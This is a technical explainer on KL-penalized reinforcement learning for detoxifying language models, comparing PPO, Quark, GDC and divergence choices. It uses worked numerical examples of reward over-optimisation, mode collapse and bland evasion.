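Here x is the prompt, y the continuation, π the policy and ρ the base model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own continuations is KL(policy ‖ base).

The penalty has two parts. The term −β log π(y | x) favours texts that the policy rarely writes, which keeps the output varied. The term +β log ρ(y | x) favours texts that the base model finds probable, which keeps the output grammatical. Ziegler and colleagues also tried a bonus for variety alone. The policy then wrote different gibberish for different prompts and scored just as high, so keeping the text readable required the comparison with the base model.

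Ziegler and colleagues give another reason for the penalty. They usually trained the reward model on texts from the base model, so its scores mean little for very different texts. They also asked people to judge only style, and say they "rely on the KL term to encourage coherence and topicality".

A coding error during the project showed that the reward shaped the content of the text while the penalty kept it fluent. The error reversed the sign of the reward, which would normally have turned the penalty into a bonus for drifting away from natural language. But it also reversed the penalty's sign, so the penalty still held the policy close to natural language. The policy therefore produced fluent text with the content raters would score lowest. Raters had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and the policy soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the prompt.

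People preferred the trained policy's continuations to the base model's in 88% of comparisons when the penalty worked as intended. But they were choosing the most positive and happy continuation, so this figure is weak evidence about fluency. The only finding Ziegler and colleagues report about fluency is that policies with a larger KL divergence got more reward and wrote less natural text.

### PPO, step by step

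The training algorithm in these experiments was proximal policy optimization, or PPO. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, developed it on simulated robots and Atari games. Applied to a language model with a toxicity reward, it repeats the following steps:

1. The policy writes continuations for a batch of prompts.
2. The classifier scores each finished continuation, which gives the reward r.
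3. The program computes how probable the continuation is under the policy and under a frozen copy of the base model, and subtracts β times the log of their ratio from r.
4. A second network, the value function, predicts the penalized reward from the text so far. The difference between the actual and the predicted reward is the advantage.
5. The program makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative advantage less probable, within limits set by clipping.

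The next table applies step 3 to three continuations of "My brother and I argued about the election at dinner, and", with invented numbers.

| Continuation | Toxicity reward | Log ratio, policy to base | Penalized reward, β = 0.05 | Penalized reward, β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither of us would pass the salt afterwards | 0.95 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| dinner the of thankful argue brother were kindly table is | 0.99 | 12 | 0.39 | 0.98 |
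| it is always good to listen and to respect other points of view | 0.99 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

A log ratio of 12 means that the policy has become about 160,000 times as likely as the base model to write the word salad, which takes only a factor of 3.3 for each of the ten words. With β = 0.05, the penalty gives the word salad the lowest score of the three. With β = 0.001, the word salad scores higher than the sentence about the salt. Neither value discourages the platitude, because the base model writes such sentences readily and the policy can write more of them without moving far. The penalty should therefore protect grammar much better than substance.

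The value function reduces noise. Toxicity rewards lie between 0 and 1, and most harmless texts score near the top, so an algorithm that used the reward directly would push up the probability of almost every sampled text. Suppose the value function predicts a penalized reward of 0.80 after this prompt. With β = 0.05, the sentence about the salt then has an advantage of 0.10 and the word salad has an advantage of −0.41, so training pushes the probability of the first up and the second down.

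Clipping limits how much the policy changes in one round. Let q be a token's probability under the policy being updated, divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the sample, and let A be its advantage. PPO maximizes the average of

min( q·A, clip(q, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A )

where clip replaces values outside the range with its nearest end. With ε = 0.2, a good token that had a probability of 10% earns nothing extra for rising above 12%, and a bad one earns nothing extra for falling below 8%. Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the algorithm on seven simulated robot tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. The version with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82. The version with neither clipping nor a penalty averaged −0.39, which is worse than no training.

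Only the KL penalty compares the policy with the base model. Clipping limits the change in each round, but each round starts where the last one ended, so the policy can still drift far from the base model. A word that gains 20% per round goes from a probability of 1% to 38% in 20 rounds, and a training run by Ziegler and colleagues had almost 2,000 rounds.

Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences. So in some experiments they set a target divergence and adjusted β automatically, by up to 2% at a time, to reach it. For positive sentiment, the target was a divergence of 10 over a 24-token continuation, or about 0.4 per token.

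This recipe is still in use. *DMoERM* (2024) describes PPO with a KL penalty as the standard algorithm for fine-tuning on human feedback, and *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) still explains PPO through clipping and a learned value function. The adjustable β has mostly gone out of use, according to *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024). Its experiments fix β at 0.05, but lower it to 0.0325 for reward models with 70 billion parameters because training with those benefited from a weaker penalty. This suggests that how strong the penalty should be depends on the quality of the reward, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

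### Quark: sorting instead of reinforcing

Lu and colleagues also want to stay close to the base model but consider PPO needlessly complicated. PPO is sensitive to noise in the reward, its value function often doubles the number of parameters to train, and its clipping range and schedule for β need tuning. Their method, Quark (Quantized Reward Konditioning), replaces the reinforcement-learning update with ordinary language-model training on texts labelled by how well they scored.

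Quark first builds a data pool by having the base model write continuations for the training prompts and scoring them with Perspective. It then sorts the pool by reward and divides it into K equal-sized quantiles. Lu and colleagues use K = 5 for toxicity. Each quantile has its own reward token, a new entry in the model's vocabulary, from r₁ for the worst fifth to r₅ for the best.

During training, the program places the matching reward token in front of each prompt and teaches the model to reproduce the continuation that followed. The objective is to maximize

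E_k E_(x,y) [ log p_θ(y | x, r_k) − β Σ_t KL( p₀(· | y_<t, x) ‖ p_θ(· | y_<t, x, r_k) ) ]

E stands for an average over examples. For each example, the program picks a quantile k from the five with equal probability, then picks a prompt x and continuation y from that quantile. The first term is the log-probability that the policy p_θ assigns to the continuation given the reward token, as in any language-model training. The second term compares the next-token distributions of the policy and the base model p₀ at each position t in the continuation, where y_<t is the text before that position. The base model is not given the reward token.

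The model therefore also trains on the toxic texts, but under a label that users won't put in front of their prompts. It learns what distinguishes the worst fifth from the best, and users add r₅, the label for the best fifth, before a prompt to generate harmless text.

Exploration follows each period of training. The current policy writes new continuations under r₅, Perspective scores them, and the program adds them to the pool and re-sorts it. In the toxicity experiment, this happened 16 times in 8,000 training steps.

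### One round on invented samples

A simplified pool might start with five continuations of the same prompt, one per quantile. A real pool holds continuations of many thousands of prompts, all sorted together. The policy trains on the five continuations and then writes five new ones under r₅, which receive rewards of 0.90, 0.95, 0.96, 0.98 and 0.99. The pool now has ten texts, two per quantile.

| Continuation in the original pool | Reward | Token before exploration | Token after exploration |
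|---|---|---|---|
| he is a complete idiot about it | 0.22 | r₁ | r₁ |
| he told me to shut up | 0.48 | r₂ | r₁ |
| neither of us would back down | 0.88 | r₃ | r₂ |
| our mother changed the subject | 0.94 | r₄ | r₃ |
| we had a nice evening | 0.97 | r₅ | r₄ |

"We had a nice evening" is no longer in the best fifth, although its reward has not changed. The standard for r₅ rises with every exploration, which lets Quark improve on the best texts that the base model wrote at the start. Only the ranking matters, so a difference between 0.97 and 0.98 can have the same effect as one between 0.22 and 0.88. If most texts are already harmless, the sorting may depend on very small differences in the classifier's score.

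The calculation for a single token shows how strong the penalty is. Before exploration, the program trains on "our mother changed the subject" under r₄. Suppose only three words can come first, and the base model gives "he" a probability of 0.6, "we" 0.3 and "our" 0.1, while the policy currently gives them 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The likelihood term is log 0.2, or −1.61. The KL divergence from base to policy is 0.19, which Lu and colleagues' β of 0.05 reduces to a penalty of 0.01. If the policy cut "he" to 0.001 and raised "we" to 0.6 and "our" to 0.399, the likelihood term would improve to −0.92 and the penalty would grow to only 0.17, so the change would improve the overall objective on this one text.

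Other texts in the same quantile would limit how far the policy could shift. Any harmless continuation that begins with "he" would have a likelihood term of log 0.001, or −6.9, for its first word. Quark trains the policy to imitate texts that the model wrote earlier, so as long as the good texts use a word, the policy can't drop it without increasing its loss. This restraint is separate from the KL penalty and may partly explain why perplexity rose only slightly in Lu and colleagues' runs without the penalty.

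The two methods also compute the penalty differently. PPO usually estimates it from the tokens the policy sampled. In the example before the cut, that estimate would be −0.69 if the policy wrote "he", 0.51 for "we" and 0.69 for "our", with an average of 0.19. Quark computes the penalty exactly by summing over the whole vocabulary at each position, which Lu and colleagues think may make training easier. The value of β doesn't carry over from one method to the other, because PPO weighs the penalty against a reward and Quark weighs it against a log-probability.

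### Results on GPT-2 Large

Lu and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large on 85,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. They tested it on the usual 10,000 non-toxic prompts and on WritingPrompts, a set of short-story prompts that the model had not been trained on. For comparison, they trained the same base model with PPO and a KL penalty.

| Prompts | Model | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Output perplexity | Dist-2 | Dist-3 |
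|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealToxicityPrompts | Base model | 0.527 | 0.520 | 11.31 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | PPO | 0.218 | 0.044 | 14.27 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | Quark | 0.196 | 0.035 | 12.47 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| WritingPrompts | Base model | 0.572 | 0.610 | 12.99 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| WritingPrompts | PPO | 0.234 | 0.048 | 15.49 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| WritingPrompts | Quark | 0.193 | 0.018 | 14.49 | 0.82 | 0.85 |

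These large reductions in toxicity came with small losses in fluency and diversity. On RealToxicityPrompts, perplexity rose by 10% with Quark and 26% with PPO. The drop in dist-2 from 0.85 to 0.80 means about 400 different word pairs in 500 words of output instead of 425. Neither policy produced gibberish like that of the run without a penalty. The results also held on story prompts, where Quark did not reduce diversity.

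Lu and colleagues caption the fluency results "As fluent as before" on their conference slides, *Controllable Text Generation with Reinforced Unlearning*, which is a slight exaggeration by their own measure. The paper's wider claim, that earlier detoxification methods generally sacrifice language quality while Quark keeps it, has a bigger problem. As in Deng and Raffel's table, the perplexities for PPLM, GeDi and DExperts come from Liu and colleagues, whose base model scored 25.45. Relative to that score, DExperts raised perplexity by 27%, about as much as PPO did in Lu and colleagues' paper. Quark still has the smallest relative increase of these methods, but the gap between it and DExperts is far narrower than it looks from the paper's perplexities of 12.47 for Quark and 32.41 for DExperts.

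Deng and Raffel's RAD, a later guided decoding method, reduced toxicity about as much as Quark without training the base model. With 20 candidates and a weight of 100, RAD cut the expected maximum toxicity of GPT-2 Large by 61% and raised perplexity by 21%. Quark cut expected maximum toxicity by 63%, but the two experiments used different versions of Perspective, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

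The size of the difference between PPO and Quark is uncertain. Lu and colleagues give no error bars because they could not do enough training runs with different random seeds, and Ziegler and colleagues had already found that seeds matter. Lu and colleagues also don't report KL divergence, the quantity this view is about, for either policy. They instead use perplexity and diversity as a proxy for how far the model has moved, which assumes the link between distance and quality that the experiment would have to demonstrate. The results show that two penalized methods can reduce toxicity and keep the text fluent, but not that Quark's text is more fluent because Quark stayed closer to its starting point.

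Quark's sentiment experiment fits the view a little better. The task was to continue negative prompts in a positive tone, which the base model almost never did. Quark did so 47% of the time, and perplexity rose from 11.42 to 14.54, or 27%, almost three times the relative increase for toxicity. Fluency fell more when the target was further from the base model's usual output, as one would expect if distance causes the damage.

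### What human readers preferred

Lu and colleagues also recruited raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Raters compared a continuation from Quark with one from another method, using Liu and colleagues' three questions on toxicity, topicality and fluency. Three people rated each pair. Each cell below gives the percentage Quark won, the percentage the other method won, and the remainder, in which neither won.

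| Prompts | Quark against | Less toxic | More topical | More fluent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealToxicityPrompts | Base model | 21 / 7 / 72 | 22 / 14 / 64 | 26 / 19 / 55 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | GeDi | 15 / 6 / 79 | 21 / 13 / 66 | 29 / 15 / 56 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | DExperts | 14 / 10 / 76 | 18 / 18 / 64 | 26 / 21 / 53 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | PPO | 12 / 12 / 76 | 22 / 14 / 64 | 28 / 18 / 54 |
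| WritingPrompts | Base model | 18 / 6 / 76 | 20 / 20 / 60 | 26 / 21 / 53 |
| WritingPrompts | GeDi | 16 / 11 / 73 | 34 / 19 / 47 | 41 / 14 / 45 |
| WritingPrompts | DExperts | 16 / 7 / 77 | 36 / 19 / 45 | 38 / 21 / 41 |
| WritingPrompts | PPO | 15 / 8 / 77 | 32 / 17 / 51 | 32 / 20 / 48 |

Raters favored Quark in 32 of 36 comparisons with the baselines, including PPLM and plain fine-tuning on non-toxic documents, and the other four were exact ties. One of the ties was with PPO on toxicity, at 12% each. The paper therefore slightly overstates the result when it says raters found Quark less toxic, more topical and more fluent than every baseline on both sets of prompts. In most comparisons, the largest share of pairs had no winner.

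The many ties on toxicity are unsurprising because raters saw individual continuations rather than the worst of 25, and perhaps only 3% of individual continuations are toxic even for the base model. The test can therefore miss large differences between methods. For example, fine-tuning on non-toxic documents left a toxicity probability of 0.360, ten times Quark's, yet on RealToxicityPrompts raters judged each of the two methods less toxic in 12% of pairs.

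Quark beats PPO on fluency in 28% of comparisons and loses in 18%. The paper mentions 1,200 comparisons across six opponents, so each percentage is based on at most 200 pairs, which would mean 56 wins and 36 losses. If the two methods were equally fluent, a gap at least that wide would occur by chance about one time in twenty. Quark leads consistently across opponents, which makes its lead more credible than a single comparison would, although the comparisons are not independent.

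Raters found Quark somewhat more fluent than the base model, although its perplexity was higher. They also found it more topical on RealToxicityPrompts and equally topical on WritingPrompts. These ratings are evidence that detoxification doesn't inevitably drive a model off topic, but they don't settle whether the text became blander.

The paper's sample texts leave some doubt on that point. After the prompt "Because what really matters is that you are into her", GPT-2 described an abusive relationship, while Quark wrote "and that you have a strong commitment to the relationship". After a prompt about President Obama and hate crimes legislation, GPT-2 wrote that he had "taken no action to rein in harassment", while Quark wrote that he "would work to ensure that the law is applied fairly". Both of Quark's sentences are fluent and on topic, but they have little content. PPO continued the second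 prompt by writing that Obama "doesn't actually believe in the concept", so a KL-penalized policy can still write something contentious. The paper prints only four prompts for this task, too few to tell how often such bland or contentious sentences occur.

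## The case that reward maximization itself causes collapse

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, think reward maximization is the wrong goal for a language model. On their account, a KL penalty works because it replaces that goal with a different one. The argument for the penalty, by contrast, is that reward maximization is a sound goal that needs a limit.

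### The best policy when only reward counts

A policy π trained on reward alone should maximize its average reward:

J(π) = Σ π(x) r(x), summed over all texts x

Expected reward is a weighted average, so it is highest when all the weight is on the largest value. If one text has a higher reward than every other, the best policy writes only that text, which is complete distribution collapse. Suppose a platitude scores 0.991 and the sentence about the salt scores 0.990. The policy loses 0.001 in reward each time it writes the sentence about the salt instead of the platitude, so the best policy never writes it.

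Korbak and colleagues point out that better exploration would not prevent collapse, since a policy that had tried every possible text would only identify more reliably which one to repeat. A better reward would not prevent it either, because even if the highest-scoring text were the best thing to write, nobody would want a model that writes only that.

Collapse is avoidable when several texts tie for the highest reward, so their claim that it is unavoidable is too strong. If every harmless text earned 1 and every toxic text earned 0, the base model with its toxic texts filtered out would already earn the highest possible reward. Raw classifier scores rarely tie, so the argument applies to the toxicity reward that Lu and colleagues used.

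Training may still concentrate probability when there are ties. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study an idealized policy that chooses among a fixed set of outcomes and follows the exact gradient of average reward. For any two outcomes i and j,

d/dt log( pᵢ / pⱼ ) = pᵢ aᵢ − pⱼ aⱼ

where p is an outcome's current probability and a is its advantage, here its reward minus the policy's current average. Each advantage is multiplied by the outcome's own probability, so the more common of two equally good outcomes pulls further ahead. In a grid puzzle with several equally rewarded regions, a PPO-like algorithm called GRPO put most of its probability on just one region, although the training included a bonus for variety. Sinha and colleagues overstate the result when they say it doesn't depend on unequal rewards. If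 all rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and nothing changes.

### What the penalty turns the goal into

With a KL penalty and a base model p₀, the policy maximizes

J(π) = Σ π(x) r(x) − β Σ π(x) log( π(x) / p₀(x) )

Since r(x) equals β log exp(r(x)/β), the two sums combine into one:

J(π) = −β Σ π(x) log( π(x) / [p₀(x) exp(r(x)/β)] )

The expression in square brackets becomes a probability distribution once we divide it by its total Z:

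π*(x) = p₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ p₀(x) exp(r(x)/β)

Substituting π* gives

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The policy does not affect the first term. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the one best policy. The policy is now trying to match a whole distribution, in which each text has its base probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. (RAD uses the same formula for one token at a time, with a weight that corresponds to 1/β.)

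Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian updating. The base model is the prior, a belief about which texts are likely before seeing evidence, and exp(r/β) is the weight of the evidence that a text is acceptable. The match is exact if r is the log probability that a text is non-toxic and β is 1. The formula then becomes P(text) × P(non-toxic | text), rescaled, which is the ideal from the discussion of guided decoding. A β of 0.1 raises the classifier's probability to the tenth power, as if ten independent classifiers had given the same score.

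The fit is looser without the logarithm. For a toxicity reward between 0 and 1, exp(r) lies between 1 and 2.72, so at a β of 1 the most harmless text is weighted at most 2.72 times as heavily as the most toxic. To suppress toxic text, the researcher has to choose a much smaller β, which also magnifies small differences in reward among harmless texts.

### Evasion before repetition

This example uses invented numbers. A prompt has four kinds of continuation, and all continuations of the same kind have the same reward. The last three columns give each kind's share under the best policy π*.

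| Continuation | Base probability | Reward | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | 0.300 | 0.10 | 18% | 0.03% | 0% |
| Critical remarks on the subject | 0.550 | 0.70 | 61% | 23% | 0% |
| Bland changes of subject | 0.149 | 0.95 | 21% | 76% | 50% |
| A repeated phrase | 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.1% | 1% | 50% |

As the penalty weakens, evasion appears well before repetition. At a β of 1, insults are still common. At 0.1 they have almost disappeared, but so has most of the criticism, and three quarters of the output changes the subject. The repeated phrase becomes common only around 0.01.

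The order follows from a formula in GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. A less probable text 2 with a higher reward draws level with text 1 when

β = (r₂ − r₁) / log( p₀(1) / p₀(2) )

Bland changes of subject become more common than critical remarks once β falls below 0.25 / log 3.7, or about 0.19. They remain the most common output until β falls below 0.05 / log 149, or about 0.01, when the repeated phrase becomes more common.

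As with the platitude in the PPO example, the KL penalty does little to prevent evasion, because the base model already writes bland text. A policy that wrote only bland text would have a KL divergence of 1.9 from the base model, compared with 6.9 for a policy that wrote only the repeated phrase. With a β of 0.1, the base model gets a penalized reward of 0.56. The all-repetition policy gets less than that, at 0.31, but the all-bland policy still gets more, at 0.76.

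*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from the same optimum that a KL penalty prevents collapse, because every text the base model can write keeps a probability above zero. This is true but of little practical use, because at a β of 0.01 the critical remarks in the example keep a probability of only about one in forty billion.

GX-Chen and colleagues conclude nearly the opposite. They describe 0.001 as a commonly used β. At that value, if two texts are equally probable under the base model and their rewards differ by 0.1, the higher-reward text becomes more than 10⁴³ times as probable as the other. This collapse is the correct solution to the penalized problem, so better optimization would only reach it more reliably. This weakens Korbak and colleagues' claim that the penalty keeps the base model's variety, because whether it does depends on β and on how far apart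 the rewards are.

The shift toward bland text also depends on the gap between the rewards of 0.70 and 0.95, which the objective amplifies. If the classifier gave critical remarks and bland text the same reward, their ratio would stay at 0.55 to 0.149 for every β.

### Training toward a chosen distribution

If a penalized policy is only approximating a distribution, one could choose the distribution first and then train the model to match it. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, did this with a method they call Generation with Distributional Control, or GDC. The user states a requirement, and the target is the distribution that meets it with the smallest KL divergence from the base model. For a yes-or-no requirement, the target is

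p(x) = p₀(x) b(x) / Z

where b(x) is 1 if the text qualifies and 0 if it doesn't. Forbidding insults in the example would leave 79% critical remarks, 21% bland text and 0.1% repetition, so the criticism survives. But someone still has to decide what qualifies. If only texts with a reward above 0.9 did, 99% of the target would be bland.

The formula gives the probability of a finished text but no way to write one, so GDC trains a policy to imitate the target:

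1. The program draws a text from a sampling model, which is the base model at first. It later replaces the sampling model with the policy whenever the policy has come closer to the target.
2. It divides the target probability of the text by its probability under the sampling model.
3. It raises the policy's probability for the text in proportion to this ratio.

Suppose the sampling model writes the repeated phrase 10% of the time, while the target share is 0.14%. Each occurrence then gets a weight of 0.014. Plain reward maximization would give each occurrence the full reward of 1.00, however common the phrase had become.

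Requirements can also apply to the output as a whole, for example that half of all generated biographies be about women. In principle, a user could guard directly against topic avoidance by requiring detoxified text to mention politics as often as before, but Khalifa and colleagues did not test this. When they required 50% of biographies to be about women, the share rose from 7% to about 36%.

For the yes-or-no case, they trained GPT-2 on 17 separate requirements: nine single words, four word lists and four classifier labels such as "very positive". None concerned toxicity, and the models wrote without a prompt. They compared GDC with three other methods. The first was REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning algorithm that raises the probability of each sampled text in proportion to its reward, which was 1 for texts that met the requirement and 0 for the rest. The second was a variant of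 REINFORCE that multiplied this reward by the text's probability under the original GPT-2. The third was the KL-penalized PPO of Ziegler and colleagues. The table describes the output for the label "very positive".

| Training method | Output |
|---|---|
| Plain REINFORCE | Different texts that repeat words, such as "High quality performance high quality performance product" |
| REINFORCE, reward multiplied by base probability | The same sentence in all 10,000 samples, thanking readers for supporting journalism |
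| PPO with a KL penalty | That sentence in 4,418 of 10,000 samples, and one other text in 3,560 |
| GDC | Varied, ordinary sentences |

Across all 17 requirements, plain REINFORCE reached its highest reward early in training, with a very large KL divergence and little variety. Multiplying the reward by the base model's probability made the text grammatical again, but the policy that maximizes this reward writes only the most probable text that meets the requirement, so rewarding fluency does not prevent collapse.

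The PPO result is harder to explain, because with a reward of 0 or 1 the optimum π* keeps all qualifying texts in their original proportions, whatever the value of β. GDC has almost the same target distribution and produces varied samples. So the optimum cannot explain why two texts made up 80% of PPO's output, and training probably failed to reach it. Korbak and colleagues distinguish between choosing a bad target and failing to reach a good one. The evasion in the four-continuation example comes from a bad target, while PPO's journalism sentence looks like a failure to reach a good one.

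Korbak and colleagues credit distribution matching for the success of KL-penalized training. They use GDC as evidence because it works by matching a distribution without maximizing reward, while reward maximization without a divergence term degenerates. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, likewise treats reinforcement learning from human feedback as a special case of distribution matching, though the PPO run shows that this special case can still collapse.

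When Khalifa and colleagues stopped training GDC after 30,000 steps, the share of texts meeting the requirement was still rising but had not reached 100%. PPO met the requirements slightly more often. This weakness in GDC would matter for toxicity because, with 25 independent continuations per prompt, even a 1% rate of toxic text would mean a toxicity probability (the chance that at least one continuation is toxic) of 22%.

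### Other ways to approach the same target

GDC minimizes the divergence from the target to the policy, KL(p ‖ π), whereas KL-penalized reinforcement learning minimizes KL(π ‖ p). In *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023) generalized the training step to work with either order and with other measures of distance. This let them hold the target fixed and vary only how the policy approached it.

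The two orders treat the same error differently. Suppose the policy writes a text 10% of the time and the target only 0.1%. The order used in GDC gives the text a weight of 0.01, so training barely reinforces it. The order used in reinforcement learning gives it a training signal of log 0.01, or −4.6, so training suppresses it. If the percentages are swapped, GDC's weight is 100 and the reinforcement learning signal is only 4.6. GDC therefore strongly reinforces texts that the policy writes too rarely, but a few such samples can dominate a training step and make it noisy.

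One experiment trained the smallest GPT-2 to write positive text, with the logarithm of a sentiment classifier's probability as the reward and a β of 0.1. The order equivalent to KL-penalized reinforcement learning gave the most positive text. The resulting policy also had low entropy, meaning that it concentrated its probability on fewer texts, and it moved far from the base model. Across the paper's tasks, GDC's order gave more variety and less control. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares both distributions with their average, fell in between and was usually a good compromise. Larger versions of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters, produced more positive text, but the ranking of the methods stayed the same.

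Two further results qualify this. When the task was to include a particular word, the reinforcement-learning order again lowered entropy, but the sentences were not significantly less diverse. When the policy's architecture could represent the target exactly, entropy dropped sharply and then recovered. Some of the lost variety may therefore be temporary or due to the model's limits, rather than a permanent effect of the objective.

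Newer proposals change the reward instead. Sinha and colleagues divide each outcome's reward by its current probability, which leads to a policy that writes each outcome in proportion to its reward. GX-Chen and colleagues adjust the rewards above a chosen threshold so that all good texts end up equally probable. Both methods rely heavily on the reward. If each kind of continuation in the example were a single text, the first method without a KL penalty would give the repeated phrase 36% of the output, more than any other text. The second, with a threshold of 0.70 and a β of 0.1, would give it a third. Spreading probability across high-reward outcomes makes sense for the molecule-design tasks in both papers, where several answers may be equally good. But endless varieties of gibberish get good toxicity scores, and spreading probability evenly over all of them would fill the output with gibberish.

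### A penalty from base to policy

The direction of the KL penalty is a separate choice. PPO usually uses the KL divergence from policy to base, which many papers call reverse KL, while Quark uses the divergence from base to policy, called forward KL. Researchers commonly expect reverse KL to make a policy concentrate on a few outputs and forward KL to make it cover everything the base model writes.

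GX-Chen and colleagues show that this expectation can fail when the policy also maximizes a reward. With a base-to-policy penalty, the best policy is

π(x) = β p₀(x) / (Λ − r(x))

where Λ is a number slightly or well above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. The formula gives these shares for the four continuations:

| Continuation | Base probability | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
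|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | 0.300 | 20% | 3% | 0.3% |
| Critical remarks on the subject | 0.550 | 59% | 18% | 2% |
| Bland changes of subject | 0.149 | 22% | 30% | 3% |
| A repeated phrase | 0.001 | 0.2% | 49% | 95% |

With the base-to-policy penalty at a β of 0.1, the average reward is 0.90, almost the same as the 0.89 under the policy-to-base penalty, so the two policies are easy to compare. The policy-to-base penalty produces 76% bland text and 1% repetition, while the base-to-policy penalty produces 30% bland text and 49% repetition and leaves some insults.

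A base-to-policy penalty grows when the policy stops producing text that the base model writes, including insults, but barely grows when the policy adds text that the base model doesn't write. It should therefore do more to prevent topic avoidance than gibberish.

Quark is a different case, because it doesn't maximize the reward directly. It trains on sampled texts sorted by reward, which changes the optimum. For a single choice, its objective is highest when

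π = (q + β p₀) / (1 + β)

where q is the distribution of choices among the best fifth of the samples. With Quark's β of 0.05, this is about 95% best fifth and 5% base model. The repeated phrase can become common only if it is already common among the samples, which is a real protection against gibberish.

It protects less against blandness. If the four continuations are treated as a single choice and the base model's samples are sorted by reward, the best fifth contains all of the bland text and only a few critical remarks, so the policy becomes 72% bland after one round. If it then adds an equal number of new samples and sorts again, the figure rises to 95%. Lu and colleagues' human raters found Quark at least as topical as the base model, so the invented rewards probably exaggerate the effect. In *SuperHF*, Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023) repeatedly trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA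 model on its own best-scoring answers. They also warn that such filtering can easily lead to collapse, and they too add a base-to-policy penalty.

Recent experiments on the order of the penalty mostly concern mathematics and programming. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to write database queries and measured how often at least one of 16 attempts was correct. This rate falls if the model keeps trying the same thing.

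| Training | Bird (the training task) | Spider (a related task) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 75.0% | 93.2% |
| No KL penalty (GRPO) | 67.7% | 80.6% |
| Policy-to-base penalty | 71.8% | 80.6% |
| Base-to-policy penalty | 71.6% | 85.7% |

On the training task, both penalties preserved about the same amount of variety. On Spider, only the base-to-policy penalty did better than no penalty. The gap was wider on mathematics problems, which were not part of the training. The average score fell from 60.4 to 52.4 without a penalty and to 48.5 with the policy-to-base penalty, but rose slightly to 61.0 with the base-to-policy penalty.

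However, some of the base-to-policy method's advantage may come from applying its penalty only to questions that the model could already answer reliably. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports the opposite ranking for mathematics with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. It says the base-to-policy penalty probably kept the output more random than is useful for mathematics.

The KL direction a paper names is also not always the one its code penalizes. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) reports that several common ways of programming the penalty do not produce the intended gradient, and that one of them penalizes the divergence in the opposite direction. Comparing the two directions therefore requires checking the code as well as the formula.

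### How close training comes to the optimum

These optimum formulas describe training that runs to the end, but real training usually stops much earlier. The equation from Sinha and colleagues gives an idea of how much this matters. If it is applied to the four continuations with no penalty, starting from the base probabilities, the average reward is 0.56. Each continuation's probability times its advantage is −0.137 for insults, 0.078 for critical remarks, 0.058 for bland text and 0.0004 for the repeated phrase. Critical remarks therefore gain probability at first relative even to bland text, which has a higher reward but is less common.

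The last stage is extremely slow. If bland text has reached 99.9% and the repeated phrase has the remaining 0.1%, the phrase gains on the bland text about 2,000 times more slowly than the critical remarks gained on the insults at the start. A run that stops early might never get near the collapse the theory predicts, even without a penalty.

Sinha and colleagues argue that the common remedies, including early stopping, only delay collapse. A long enough delay is sufficient for someone who needs one finished model. But their equation treats each outcome separately, whereas in a real network an update that favours one text changes the probabilities of many others. The policy that Ziegler and colleagues trained without a penalty did end in gibberish, and plain REINFORCE degenerated early in Khalifa and colleagues' experiments. Early stopping works only if someone checks the text as well as the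 reward.

Penalized training on toxicity has so far seemed to cause less collapse than the theory's worst case, and Lu and colleagues' PPO policy lost only a little variety. One likely reason is that most continuations already score close to the maximum, so their rewards differ little. At a β of 0.05, a reward difference of 0.01 between two texts changes the ratio of their probabilities by a factor of only 1.2, compared with 22,000 at a β of 0.001.

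The outcome therefore depends on β, but the theory doesn't say how to choose it, and Korbak and colleagues admit that the Bayesian view offers little guidance on such settings. Because only the ratio of reward to β enters the formula, a value that works for one classifier may be useless for another with a different scale. Calculating the point at which evasion takes over would require the base probability and reward of every relevant kind of text, which nobody has for a real model. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) argues that the quality of the base model matters too, because a penalty preserves useful variety when the model is capable but holds back learning when it is weak.

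There may also be no good value of β. In the four-continuation example, a β of 0.2 reduces insults from 30% to 1.4% but increases bland changes of subject from 15% to 48%. A β of 0.5 limits bland changes of subject to 28% but leaves insults at 10%. Filtering out the insults would remove all of them and increase bland changes of subject to only 21%, and no β achieves that with these rewards.

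## The case that a toxicity score rewards saying nothing

In the four-continuation example, which used illustrative numbers, weakening the KL penalty replaced criticism with bland changes of subject because the bland text had the higher reward. People who blame the reward itself think real toxicity scores also favour empty text, and that better optimization would not remove this bias.

### Why an empty reply scores well

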